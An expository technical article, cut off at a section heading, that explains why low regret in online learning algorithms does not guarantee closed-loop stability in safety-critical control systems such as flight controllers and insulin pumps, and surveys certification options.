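# Certifying that online learning algorithms stay stable in safety-critical real-time systems

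## Online learning, feedback and what a regret bound says

An online learning algorithm updates its parameters after each new observation while it is in use. For example, a spam filter might adjust its word weights after every email. In most machine learning, engineers train a model on stored data, freeze its parameters and then release it, so the deployed model is the one they tested. An online learning algorithm (called the "learner" when it is one component of a larger system) has no final version because its parameters keep changing in response to new observations.

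This matters far more when the algorithm controls something physical than when it filters spam. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. It is real-time if each output has a deadline, after which even a correct answer counts as a failure. An aircraft's flight control system is both. Such systems usually need certification, a regulator's formal finding, based on evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. For a learner, that evidence has to cover every set of parameters the algorithm could reach in service, which is much more to examine than one frozen model.

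Some systems already adapt in operation, such as NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket of the Artemis Moon programme, which has an adaptive component in its baseline flight control. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes how this component multiplies a conventional controller's commands by a gain that changes during the ascent. The gain rises when the rocket responds sluggishly, falls when high-frequency vibration shows up in the commands, and otherwise drifts back to 1. An early design limited the gain to between 0.5 and 2. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight of November 2022, it mostly stayed within 10% of 1. The same type of rocket launched four astronauts around the Moon on 1 April 2026, and an early NASA assessment found that the rocket had placed their spacecraft accurately. But an accurate ascent is weak evidence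 about any adaptive component, since the conventional controller can handle expected conditions without help.

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin-dosing system for people with diabetes, adapts over a much longer period. According to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, it needs only the user's body weight to start. According to the clearance summary (copy hosted by Innolitics), it calculates a dose every five minutes from glucose sensor readings. One of its three dosing algorithms continually adapts to the user's background need for insulin.

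### The protocol and the definition of regret

Online learning theory treats the process as a repeated game. In round t, the learner chooses parameters xₜ from a permitted set K. The environment then reveals a loss function fₜ, which assigns a loss to every choice in K. The learner incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ) and updates its parameters for the next round.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019), the standard textbook account, makes no statistical assumption about where the loss functions come from. An adversary may pick them, even in response to the learner's choices. The losses must be bounded, because otherwise the adversary could make the first loss so much larger than all later ones that the learner never recovers. The set K of allowed choices must also be bounded or otherwise limited, or the adversary could penalise every choice the learner tries and leave some untried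 choice with no loss. In the convex version of the game, K contains the straight line between any two of its points, and each loss function is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

Since an adversary can make every choice costly, no algorithm can promise a low total loss. The theory therefore compares the learner with an alternative that somebody could pick only in hindsight. Static regret uses the best single choice u:

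Regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min over u in K of Σ fₜ(u)

Both sums run from round 1 to round T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per round goes to zero, which Hazan takes as the mark of a good algorithm. Dynamic regret replaces the single u with a sequence u₁, u₂, … that can change each round. The difficulty of the comparison depends on the path length P, the total distance the sequence travels.

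### The proof for online gradient descent

The simplest algorithm that achieves low regret is projected online gradient descent. Write ∇ₜ for the gradient of fₜ at xₜ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learner takes a step of size ηₜ in the opposite direction. If the step leads out of K, the learner moves to the nearest point inside (the "projection"):

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ − ηₜ∇ₜ)

Let D be the diameter of K, the largest distance between two of its points, and let G be an upper bound on the length of every gradient. Hazan proves that step sizes ηₜ = D/(G√t) keep the regret at or below (3/2)·G·D·√T. The proof is short, and anyone judging a certification should know where it uses boundedness.

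It starts from convexity. A bowl-shaped function lies above its tangents, so the excess loss in one round satisfies

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ∇ₜ·(xₜ − u)

Nothing has to be bounded for this. The next step follows the squared distance between the learner and u. Projection onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of the set, so the update gives

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2ηₜ∇ₜ·(xₜ − u) + ηₜ²‖∇ₜ‖²

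Rearranging, and replacing ‖∇ₜ‖ with G, yields

2∇ₜ·(xₜ − u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/ηₜ + ηₜG²

**Here the proof assumes bounded gradients.** A single round with an enormous gradient would break the inequality.

When the inequality is summed over all T rounds, most of the distance terms cancel, leaving each ‖xₜ − u‖² with weight 1/ηₜ − 1/ηₜ₋₁ (with 1/η₀ set to zero). These weights are positive because the step sizes shrink, so the proof can replace every squared distance with its upper bound D². **This step assumes a bounded parameter set.** The weights add up to the reciprocal of the last step size, G√T/D, so the distance terms contribute at most G·D·√T. The gradient terms contribute G² times the sum of the step sizes, which is at most 2·G·D·√T because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T. The total, 3·G·D·√T, bounds twice the regret, and halving it gives the theorem.

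Changing the step size reduces one contribution but increases the other. Small steps leave the learner far from u for a long time, while large steps make it move too far in response to each new loss. The 1/√t schedule balances the two contributions, but an engineer needs to know D and G beforehand to set it.

Suppose a controller updates 100 times a second for 100 seconds, so T is 10,000. The bound on total excess loss is then 150·G·D, an average of 0.015·G·D per round. Under the assumptions, the excess loss in any one round can be as large as G·D.

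In general, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Hazan shows this with loss functions drawn by coin toss. Every choice then has an expected loss of zero, but heads and tails usually come out unequal, so the best fixed choice in hindsight has a total loss below zero, by an amount that grows like √T on average. Under the stronger assumption that every loss function curves upwards at a rate of at least α, steps of size 1/(αt) reduce the regret to at most G²(1 + log T)/(2α).

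The same argument covers a moving comparison. When the comparator shifts by a distance δ between rounds, its squared distance from the learner can jump by at most 2Dδ. With a constant step size η these jumps add D·P/η, and the bound on dynamic regret becomes

D²/(2η) + D·P/η + η·G²·T/2

Zinkevich proved a bound of this form in 2003. As *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) points out, the best η depends on the path length, which is typically unknown.

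Steady drift is the hard case for control. An aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the best parameters shift throughout the flight. If they move a distance v every round, P grows in proportion to T, and even with the best constant η, the bound on average regret per round does not fall below about G·√(2Dv), however long the flight lasts. If the parameters move fast enough to cross the whole of K in 10,000 rounds, that floor is roughly 0.014·G·D. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) addresses this case by bounding the excess loss in each round instead of the sum, assuming that the loss functions change gradually. A bound on each round is closer to what a certifier needs, but it still limits loss and not the aircraft's motion.

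### Closing the loop

Control engineers call the physical system they control the "plant". Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine its future behavior. Feedback means using measurements of the plant to choose the next input.

Take a shower with an automatic mixing valve. The plant is the water and the pipework, and in a simplified version the state is a single number: the error eₜ, in degrees, between the water and the temperature the bather wants. At each adjustment the valve removes a fraction k of the error. Other things disturb the temperature too, such as a neighbour who opens a tap, and wₜ stands for their effect:

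eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)·eₜ + wₜ

With k = 0.5 and no disturbance, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. This is called asymptotic stability, which means that after a small disturbance the state stays close to its target and returns to it. The shower has this property for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 2.1 the valve overshoots, making each error 1.1 times the previous one with the opposite sign, and an error of one degree grows to more than ten degrees after 25 adjustments.

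Asymptotic stability describes recovery from a single disturbance, but neighbours use water all morning. Bounded-input stability covers repeated disturbances by requiring that those of limited size produce only errors of limited size. If no disturbance exceeds one degree, the valve with k = 0.5 keeps the error below two degrees plus a fraction of the starting error, and that fraction halves with each adjustment. Input-to-state stability is a guarantee of this form, with one term set by the size of the disturbances and another that depends on the starting state and fades over time.

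Suppose the valve learns k while somebody is in the shower. Plant and learner then form a closed loop, because the learner's outputs affect the data it sees next. If the loss is half the squared error after the adjustment, its gradient with respect to k is −eₜ·eₜ₊₁, which grows roughly with the square of the error. The constant G in the regret proof therefore exists only if the temperature error stays bounded, which is what a certifier of the valve would want to establish. Projection does not solve the problem either, because a bounded set can contain unstable values of k. For example, if k may range from 0 to 3, the loop is unstable for the third of that range above 2.

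*Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) identifies a basic difference between online learning and adaptive control, the branch of engineering in which the controller's parameters are adjusted during operation. In ordinary online regression, the inputs at time t do not depend on the learner's earlier parameters, so assuming they are bounded is reasonable. In adaptive control, the inputs are the states of the plant, which depend partly on the earlier parameters, so their boundedness must be proved.

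The two fields began with the same gradient descent rule. Gibson and Acharya trace them to publications a year apart, Whitaker's 1959 work on adjusting aircraft controllers, known as the MIT rule, and Widrow and Hoff's 1960 method for training a pattern classifier. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that control engineers soon realised the MIT rule can cause instability, especially when there is a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Control engineers turned to stability proofs, while learning theorists took up regret, a measure from the 1950s theory of repeated games.

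### Why live operation raises the stakes

A controller's mistake changes the state of the plant and therefore what the learner observes next, whereas a spam filter's mistake does not affect which emails arrive. This changes what regret means. The regret theorem still holds, because it allows loss functions that depend on the learner's choices, but it evaluates the comparator on the loss functions that the learner's behaviour produced. Better parameters, used from the start, would have taken the plant through different states and led to different losses. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) makes the same distinction between the standard setting, where choices are not coupled across time, and control, where they are.

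Good predictions are not enough to show that the learning process has settled. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in neural networks that update during operation, the prediction error can vanish without the parameters converging to their correct values, because many parameter settings produce the same output. Such a network can predict well on today's data but respond badly when the aircraft enters a part of its flight range which that data did not cover.

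Human supervision offers limited help at these speeds. The badly tuned shower valve multiplied its error tenfold in 25 adjustments. At 100 adjustments a second, the same growth would take a quarter of a second, too little time for a pilot to notice the fault, work out its cause and take over. An insulin pump user has more time to step in between doses, but may be asleep.

Because a regret bound averages loss over all rounds, it also permits short runs of large losses. In the numerical case above, the bound allowed a total excess loss of 150·G·D over 100 seconds. A controller could incur the largest permitted excess loss in each of 150 consecutive rounds, which last 1.5 seconds, and still satisfy the bound by matching the comparator exactly in all the others. Poor choices over 1.5 seconds matter little to a company that places online advertisements, because later rounds dilute the loss, but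 an aircraft can exceed its structural limits in that time, and accurate control over the rest of the flight does not undo the damage.

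## Why low regret does not by itself mean stability

Suppose the learner that makes 10,000 updates at 100 a second tunes a single controller parameter, with D = 2 and G = 5. Its regret bound is then 1,500 and the excess loss in one step can reach 10, so the bound allows the 150 consecutive worst-case steps described above. If the parameter values in those 1.5 seconds made a deviation grow by 2% per update, the deviation would end up more than 19 times as large.

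The bound can allow more than 150 such steps, because a learner sometimes does better than the comparator. If its loss is 0.1 lower than the comparator's in all the remaining steps, it can take 247 worst-case steps and still satisfy the bound. Longer operation also allows more worst-case steps. Over a million updates, a little under three hours, the bound on average excess loss per step falls from 0.15 to 0.015, but the bound on the total rises to 15,000, which is enough for 15 seconds of worst-case steps.

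The theorem does not rule out a bad run of this length, but a particular algorithm may behave much better. Gradient descent, however, can produce a run about this long after a sudden fault. Its steps shrink over time, and near the end of the 10,000 updates it moves the parameter by at most 0.02 per update. Suppose the loss is five times the distance to the best parameter, and 100 updates before the end, a jammed control surface shifts the best parameter from one end of the permitted set to the other. Gradient descent then needs all 100 updates, or one second, to reach the new best parameter. Its excess loss over that parameter starts at 10 and adds up to about 500.

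Static regret falls by about 500 during that second. The old parameter is still the best fixed choice for the whole run, so the comparator loses 10 in every step after the fault, while the learner loses less. Dynamic regret does count the 500, but its bound includes a path-length term, and with a constant step size of 0.004 the jump raises the bound by 1,000.

### Boundedness as an assumption

In the shower valve example, the constant G exists only if the plant's state stays bounded. Some regret theorems for control assume such bounds explicitly. Nonhoff and Müller (2021), in *Data-driven online convex optimization for control of dynamical systems*, bound the dynamic regret of a controller for a linear plant with unknown equations. Their proof needs losses that curve upwards at a minimum rate and whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit. No function has both properties everywhere (the slope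 of x² is 2x, which grows without limit), so they assume that the plant's inputs and outputs stay within a bounded set. They call this assumption reasonable and mention another proof technique that avoids the slope limit but needs extra conditions.

*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a regret bound of order T^(3/4) for a walking robot's controller, assuming that the systems the learner estimates are stable. A certifier therefore cannot cite this bound as evidence of stability.

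Some stronger results prove boundedness instead of assuming it. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, studies a learner that fits a model, possibly a neural network, to all past data by least squares. The controller applies the input that would bring the next output exactly to its target if the model were right. Regret here is the sum of squared differences between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's. Li proves that this regret grows more slowly than T, without assuming bounded signals. Li also proves that, as a result, the average squared input and output stay bounded, the average squared tracking error falls to the level of the noise, and the largest squared output so far grows more slowly than T.

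The limit on the largest output is much weaker than a safety limit. For example, an output could stay near its target except at steps t = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it has a spike of height t^0.4. This output would satisfy all three conditions, yet its spike at step 1,048,576 would be 256 units high.

Li also gives an example in which the learner fits all its past data perfectly while the output doubles at every step. The model has one parameter, θ, and includes a force that acts only when the output is within 0.25 of θ. The true θ is 0, the output starts at 1, and the target is 0. At each step the learner sets its estimate of θ to the current output, where it has no data yet. The model then predicts a downward push of twice the output, and the controller applies an equal input to cancel it. The real plant has no such force there, so the input doubles the output. No earlier output lies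 within 0.25 of the new estimate, so the model still fits the past data exactly.

Li's theorem excludes endless growth of this kind by requiring θ to stay in a known bounded set. If the set runs from −1,000 to 1,000, the output climbs to 1,024, which is too large for the learner to match with any θ in the set, and drops to zero at the next step. The regret stops growing at about 1.4 million, so the average regret tends to zero, as the theorem guarantees. But the output passes 100 three steps before the peak, so a plant with a structural limit of 100 would already have failed.

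### What the learner is compared with

Regret is measured relative to a comparator, so a learner with zero regret can still perform as badly as that comparator. Suppose the shower valve may only use values of k between 2.1 and 3. The best fixed choice is 2.1, which makes the temperature error grow by 10% at every adjustment. A learner that uses 2.1 from the start has zero regret, but the loop is unstable. This could happen by accident if the permitted range was 1.05 to 1.5, which is safe, and a plumber then fitted a valve that responds twice as strongly. The same settings would then act like values from 2.1 to 3.

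One remedy is to restrict the benchmark. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) compares the learner with the best steady state that a stabilising controller could reach, and requires these controllers to converge at or above a minimum rate. This makes the comparison meaningful, but a bound on the sum still does not limit the peak.

The comparison must also account for how past decisions affect future losses. Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, compares the learner's loss with the loss of each benchmark policy along its counterfactual trajectory, meaning the states and inputs the policy would have produced under the same disturbances. The learner chooses which of these trajectories to follow. When it switches, it can change the input at once, but the plant's state still reflects earlier inputs. Xu's regret bound therefore adds a recovery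 term for each switch, which depends on the total deviation from the new trajectory while the state converges to it. A gap of one degree adds up to two degrees of deviation if feedback halves the gap at each step, but to 100 degrees if feedback removes only 1% per step.

Even this more careful comparison does not establish stability. Xu proves that sublinear regret is possible for some plants that no controller can stabilise. If no input affects some part of the state, that part is the same on every trajectory and cancels when the costs are subtracted. Xu's example is load balancing in a distribution network, where internal flows can move load but cannot change the total. The total is harmless in that example, but the argument also applies when the shared part of the state grows without limit.

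### When regret does imply stability

*A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) describes regret as closely related to the stability of the closed loop. Karapetyan and colleagues proved such a link in 2022 for linear plants with adversarially chosen disturbances and linear state feedback, where the input is the state multiplied by a constant or time-varying gain. In this setting, linear regret, meaning regret that grows no faster than in proportion to T, implies asymptotic stability.

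The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with a single state variable and a constant gain. The closed loop is then

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + wₜ

where no disturbance wₜ is larger than 1 and the cost of each step is the squared state plus the squared input. A good benchmark keeps the state bounded, so its total cost is at most c·T for some constant c. If the controller's regret is at most r·T for every disturbance sequence, its own total cost is at most (c + r)·T, and so is the sum of its squared states.

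This requires |a| < 1, which is asymptotic stability. If |a| > 1, the squared states grow exponentially and their sum eventually exceeds any multiple of T. If a = 1, the adversary can push by 1 in the same direction at every step, so the state after t steps is t and the sum of squares is about T³/3. If a = −1, the adversary gets the same sum by alternating the direction.

Linear regret is enough here, even though it counts as failure in online learning. When losses are bounded, every algorithm satisfies a linear regret bound, because it can lose at most G·D per step. A quadratic cost on an unbounded state has no upper limit, so even a linear bound rules out many trajectories. The disturbances also matter, because without them a loop with a = 1 would stay wherever it started and incur the same cost at every step. Its regret would be linear, but the state would never return to its target.

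Karapetyan and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Regret is linear if bounded inputs produce bounded states and the state transition matrices are summable. These matrices describe how much of a disturbance remains at a later time, and they are summable if the remainders add up to a finite total. For example, if the state is multiplied by a constant a at each step, with |a| < 1, the total is 1/(1 − |a|). Under these conditions the state is bounded, so the cost per step is bounded and the total cost grows at most linearly.

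Asymptotic stability alone is not enough for this converse when the gain varies with time. Suppose the state is multiplied by t/(t + 1) at step t. An undisturbed state then shrinks like 1/t, but a constant disturbance of 1 makes it grow to about t/2. The converse also gives no better bound than linear regret, since a stable but badly tuned controller can incur a little extra loss at every step forever.

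The theorem has two limits that matter in certification. First, the proof sketched above varies the disturbances while the gain stays fixed. A learner computes its gain from measured states, so different disturbances lead to different gains, the closed loop is no longer linear, and the argument does not carry over directly. Second, an asymptotically stable loop can still have large excursions. For example, suppose two state variables each keep 90% of their value at every step, and the first also receives ten times the second. This loop is asymptotically stable, but if the first variable starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first climbs to nearly 39 before it decays.

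### Why the cost must depend on the whole state

The proof relied on large states having a high cost. For example, an aircraft controller's cost might include the height error and the elevator movement but not the bending of the wing. If a vibration in the wing grows by 10% per update, it is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. The controller's regret can still be zero, because the vibration never enters the cost. Giving every state variable a positive weight in the cost prevents this. Control engineers often use a weaker condition called detectability, which requires every part of the state that does not die out by itself to affect the cost.

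Discounting can undo this protection even when every state variable has a positive weight. A discounted cost multiplies the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the weight on distant states shrinks towards zero. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) note in *Discounted LQR* that a small discount factor can let a learner work with less data, but the controller with the lowest discounted cost may be unstable.

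A one-dimensional example shows how. Let the next state be 1.2 times the current state plus the input, let each step cost the squared state plus the squared input, and set γ = 0.1. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The lowest achievable cost from a starting state x is P·x², and in this case the equation that de Brusse and colleagues give for P (the Riccati equation) reduces to

P = 1 + 0.144·P/(1 + 0.1·P)

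Its positive solution is P ≈ 1.148. The optimal input is −0.12·P/(1 + 0.1·P) ≈ −0.124 times the state, so the state grows by a factor of 1.2 − 0.124 ≈ 1.076 at each step. After 100 steps it is about 1,600 times its starting size.

The discounted cost still stays finite. The squared state grows by a factor of 1.159 per step, but the discount multiplies it by 0.1, so each step contributes only 0.116 times as much as the one before. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the cost is finite exactly when √γ times the state's per-step growth factor is below 1. With γ = 0.1, the cost is finite for any growth factor below 3.16.

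The table compares three controllers for this plant, each starting from a state of 1.

| Input | Growth factor | State after 100 steps | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 83 million | 1.168 |
| −0.124 × state (optimal) | 1.076 | 1,600 | 1.148 |
| −0.3 × state | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 1.186 |

The only stable controller has the highest cost. A learner that minimised regret against the discounted optimum would move away from the stable controller and towards an unstable one.

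De Brusse and colleagues explain the failure in terms of Lyapunov functions. The optimal cost P·x² always decreases along the motion of a fictitious plant whose growth factor is √γ times that of the real plant, but it may increase along the motion of the real plant. They provide a test based on P that guarantees stability if passed. In the example above, their test passes for every γ above about 0.161, exactly where the optimal controller becomes stable, while an older test requires γ above about 0.306.

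A discount factor of 0.1 is extremely low, and raising it is the usual way to restore stability, but raising it can also make a stable controller unstable. In a two-variable example by de Brusse and colleagues, the optimal controller is stable when the discount factor γ is below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. An engineer who has checked stability at one discount factor should therefore check again after changing it.

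### Nonlinear plants without noise

Nonhoff and Müller (2022), in *On the relation between dynamic regret and closed-loop stability*, allow the plant and the controller to be nonlinear but assume no disturbances. The losses change over time, for example because energy prices vary, and the learner sees each loss only after acting. Each loss is zero at one steady state of the plant and positive everywhere else, so it depends on the whole state. They call dynamic regret bounded if it never exceeds a constant plus a multiple of the path length of the best steady state and its input.

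Under their theorem, if a learner has bounded dynamic regret for every permitted sequence of losses, then the optimal steady state is asymptotically stable when the loss is constant. A constant loss has zero path length, so the total regret is finite however long the system runs. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, defined as the total future regret given the current states of the plant and the learner. After each step, V falls by the loss just incurred, which is positive unless the plant is already at its target. V therefore never grows, and it tends to zero because the total regret is finite.

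The proof also needs V to be small when the plant and learner both start close to their targets and large when they start far away. A plant that starts exactly at its target can still move away at first if the learner starts with poor parameters, and the theorem allows this.

Bounded regret is a much stronger condition than the √T regret of online gradient descent. Suppose the plant sits at its target except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it lands the same distance away each time and incurs a loss of 1. The regret after T steps is about √T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. But the plant is not asymptotically stable, because it never stops leaving the target.

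Nonhoff and Müller show that stability does not guarantee low regret either, because a stable system can converge too slowly. In their example, the distance to the target after t steps is 1/t of the starting distance. The plant is asymptotically stable, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, and so does the regret. With a modified controller, the distance falls as 1/t². The sum of these distances is finite, and the regret is bounded provided the losses are not too steep and do not change too often.

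These theorems don't cover a nonlinear learner subject to disturbances, such as an aircraft that learns in turbulence, which is the case a certifier is most likely to face. Karapetyan and colleagues allow disturbances but require linear feedback, while Nonhoff and Müller allow a nonlinear learner but no disturbances. *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) proves that the system is stable and that states and inputs stay within their limits at all times, but only for a linear plant and a controller designed to keep regret below a fixed multiple of the disturbance energy.

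### Algorithmic stability is a different property

In learning theory, "stability" describes the algorithm alone, and means that a single data point has little influence on its output. Ross and Bagnell (2011), in *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability*, call a learner online stable if leaving out the newest data point changes the loss on that point by an amount that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They prove that this is enough for average regret to vanish if the learner always minimises its past losses plus a penalty term whose influence fades.

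Saha, Jain and Tewari (2012), in *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning*, measure stability by how far the parameters move. They call a learner stable if the total distance between successive parameter settings grows more slowly than T. They also define forward regret, the regret the learner would have if it could choose its parameters for each round after seeing that round's loss. If L is the steepest slope of any loss, then

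Regret ≤ L × (total distance moved) + forward regret

Both terms are necessary. A learner that never changes its parameters is perfectly stable in this sense, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. Online gradient descent passes the test easily. In the example with D = 2 and T = 10,000, its parameters move a total distance of at most 2·D·√T = 400, or an average of at most 0.04 per update.

Stability in Saha and colleagues' sense, meaning that the parameter moves little between adjustments, neither implies closed-loop stability nor follows from it. A shower valve fixed at k = 2.1 never moves its parameter, yet the temperature error grows until the water is scalding or freezing. A valve that alternates between k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 is unstable in their sense because its parameter moves by 1 at every adjustment, but the temperature error halves every time. A certification file that describes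 a learner as "stable" therefore has to specify whether the claim concerns the algorithm or the closed loop.

Making a learner more stable can even endanger the stability of the system it controls. Saha and colleagues show how to turn any learner with sublinear regret into a stable one. The new learner holds its parameters fixed for a batch of about √T rounds, then passes the batch's average loss to the original learner, which makes a single update. For 10,000 rounds, that means one update every 100 rounds. In the gradient descent example, this limits total movement to 200 but raises the regret bound from 1,500 to 15,000. At 100 rounds a second, the controller would also keep each setting for one second. If a setting made an error grow by 10% per round, the error would be almost 14,000 times as large by the next update.

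## Deciding whether to learn in operation and which stability property to claim

The first decision is whether the system needs to learn in operation. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) points out that civil aviation certification assumes the applicant (the company seeking approval) completely specifies and verifies correct behaviour before operation. A system that learns in operation fits that assumption badly. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, calls it good practice to use a non-adaptive controller wherever one performs acceptably, because engineers have proven methods for judging its stability.

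### Four ways to handle a changing plant

| Option | What it can handle | What the applicant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Gain scheduling: stored settings for each operating condition | Changes that designers foresaw and sensors can measure, such as airspeed | Each setting is stable, and so is the movement between settings |
| A model frozen after training | Complicated relationships that do not change | The model behaves acceptably over its whole input range |
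| A frozen model with checked updates | Slow changes, such as wear, that can wait for the next release | The same, again for every release |
| Learning in operation within fixed bounds | Changes that nobody can foresee or measure directly | Every path the parameters could take within the bounds is safe, and so is the switch to a fallback |

With gain scheduling, engineers design a controller for each of many flight conditions and store its settings, called gains. The flight computer looks up the gains for the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch et al., 2016) does not count this as adaptation, because engineers determine all the gains by analysis before the flight. They can test each set of gains at its flight condition with standard methods.

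Separate tests are not enough, however. Consider a simplified aircraft whose pitch error e, the angle in degrees between the nose and its commanded position, obeys

e″ = −2e′ − k·e + w

Here e′ is the rate at which the error changes, e″ is its acceleration, k is the strength of the correction and w is the effect of gusts. Without gusts, the error dies out for every fixed k above zero. But suppose k jumps to 36 whenever the nose moves towards its target and to 4 whenever it moves away. The nose then picks up speed on the way in and meets little resistance on the way out. The error grows by 22% with each half-swing, so an error of one degree reaches nine degrees in about ten seconds.

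A stable system can amplify an error for a while before the error decays, and badly timed changes to its settings can keep it amplifying errors. Shamma and Athans explain this mechanism in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants* and prove that the system stays stable if the settings change slowly enough, even over a wide range.

Gain scheduling also requires a list of conditions to schedule for. Jacklin points out that no finite list can cover every degree of structural damage or control surface failure.

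A frozen model does not change in operation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that converts the sensor signals in a fuel tank into a fuel level, replacing a very large look-up table. Its developers trained it on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, then fixed its parameters and showed mathematically that its output stayed well behaved between the test points. For any frozen model, Wilkinson and colleagues ask for complete training data, independent verification data, an analysis of the whole input range, and evidence that the applicant has disabled the learning mechanism so that the system cannot start adapting by accident.

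The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls frozen systems "learned AI" and systems that keep changing in operation "learning AI". Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a manufacturer may retrain learned AI on service data, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can release updates. Nobody can assure every version of a learning AI separately, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations.

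Fixed bounds, like the gain limits on the SLS rocket's adaptive component, make that task smaller. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend holding each learned parameter to a known range and reverting to a fallback if it leaves that range, but they warn that the sudden switch may dangerously disturb the aircraft. If the learner sets the controller's gains directly, there may be no trustworthy range or fallback. Bounds can also hide a growing need for correction. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) lists "boundary saturation" as a failure mode, in which repeated evidence in one direction pushes a setting to its limit and projection conceals any further pressure. The setting then looks steady however much more correction the plant needs.

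The decision to learn in operation depends mainly on whether sensors can measure the change and how quickly the system must respond. Gain scheduling is enough when the plant changes with operating conditions in a known and predictable way, according to *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*. A checked update can correct for wear over several months, but it would come too late for a damaged aircraft tail, which also may not match any condition stored in the gain schedule.

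Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, make a broader case for learning in operation. They argue that open roads will always produce situations missing from a driverless car's training data, and that more data alone cannot solve this. This is only a reason to want learning, since they leave the full stability conditions to a companion paper and tests on particular tasks to later studies. An applicant would still have to show that none of the simpler options covers the change in question.

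### Seven properties that "stability" can mean

In the formulas below, x(t) is the state measured from its target, x₀ is the starting state, w is the disturbance, y is an output such as the pitch error, and ‖·‖ denotes size.

| Property | Formula | Hazard covered | Hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded signals | ‖x(t)‖ ≤ B at all times, for some finite B | Growth without limit | A value of B that the structure cannot withstand |
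| Asymptotic stability | ‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, t) | Failure to settle after one upset | Slow recovery, lasting disturbances |
| Exponential stability | ‖x(t)‖ ≤ m·e^(−λt)·‖x₀‖ | Slow recovery after one upset | Lasting disturbances |
| Input-to-state stability | ‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, t) + γ(max ‖w‖) | Repeated gusts | Gusts larger than the claim assumes |
| Finite gain | ∫‖y‖² dt ≤ g²·∫‖w‖² dt + c | Large amplification of a disturbance's total energy | Short, high peaks |
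| Region of attraction R | x(t) → 0 for every x₀ in R | Upsets too large to recover from | A limit crossed on the way back |
| Constraint set S | If x₀ is in S, x(t) stays in S | Exceeding a physical limit | Endless oscillation inside S |

The function β grows with the starting error and decays to zero over time, while γ grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. Exponential stability replaces β with a specific formula, in which the constant m limits the overshoot and the constant λ sets the speed of recovery. B, c and the gain g are also constants.

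For linear plants with fixed settings, asymptotic stability implies input-to-state stability. Nonlinear plants are different, as Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, shows with the equation

x′ = −x + (x² + 1)·w

Without a disturbance, this is x′ = −x, which is exponentially stable. Under a constant disturbance of 1, a state that starts at zero grows to infinity in about 2.4 seconds.

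Sontag obtains this equation from a controller that cancels the plant's nonlinear behaviour. Subtracting a further x from the control input changes the closed loop to x′ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)·w, and the same disturbance then moves the state only to about 0.57. Sontag proves that such a redesign exists for every plant that feedback can stabilise and whose inputs enter its equations linearly. A learner's output equals the correct output plus an error, which acts on the plant like a disturbance. If the loop is input-to-state stable with respect to such errors, bounded learning errors cause only bounded deviations.

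Finite gain compares the energies of signals, meaning their squared sizes added up over time. A deviation of 10 degrees for a hundredth of a second has the same energy as a deviation of 1 degree for a second, but it may break something that the smaller deviation would not.

A region of attraction often has an edge because actuators have limits. Suppose a pitch error x grows at half its size per second and the elevator can reduce it by at most 5 degrees per second, so x′ = 0.5x + u with u between −5 and 5. No controller can recover from an error of 10 degrees or more. Below that, recovery depends on the learner's parameters. With u = −g·x, an error of 8 degrees shrinks if g is 1 but grows if g is 0.4, and reaches 10 degrees in just over two seconds. The learner has to raise g before then, so the region of attraction must include the learner's starting parameters as well as the aircraft's starting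 state.

### What a checkable claim contains

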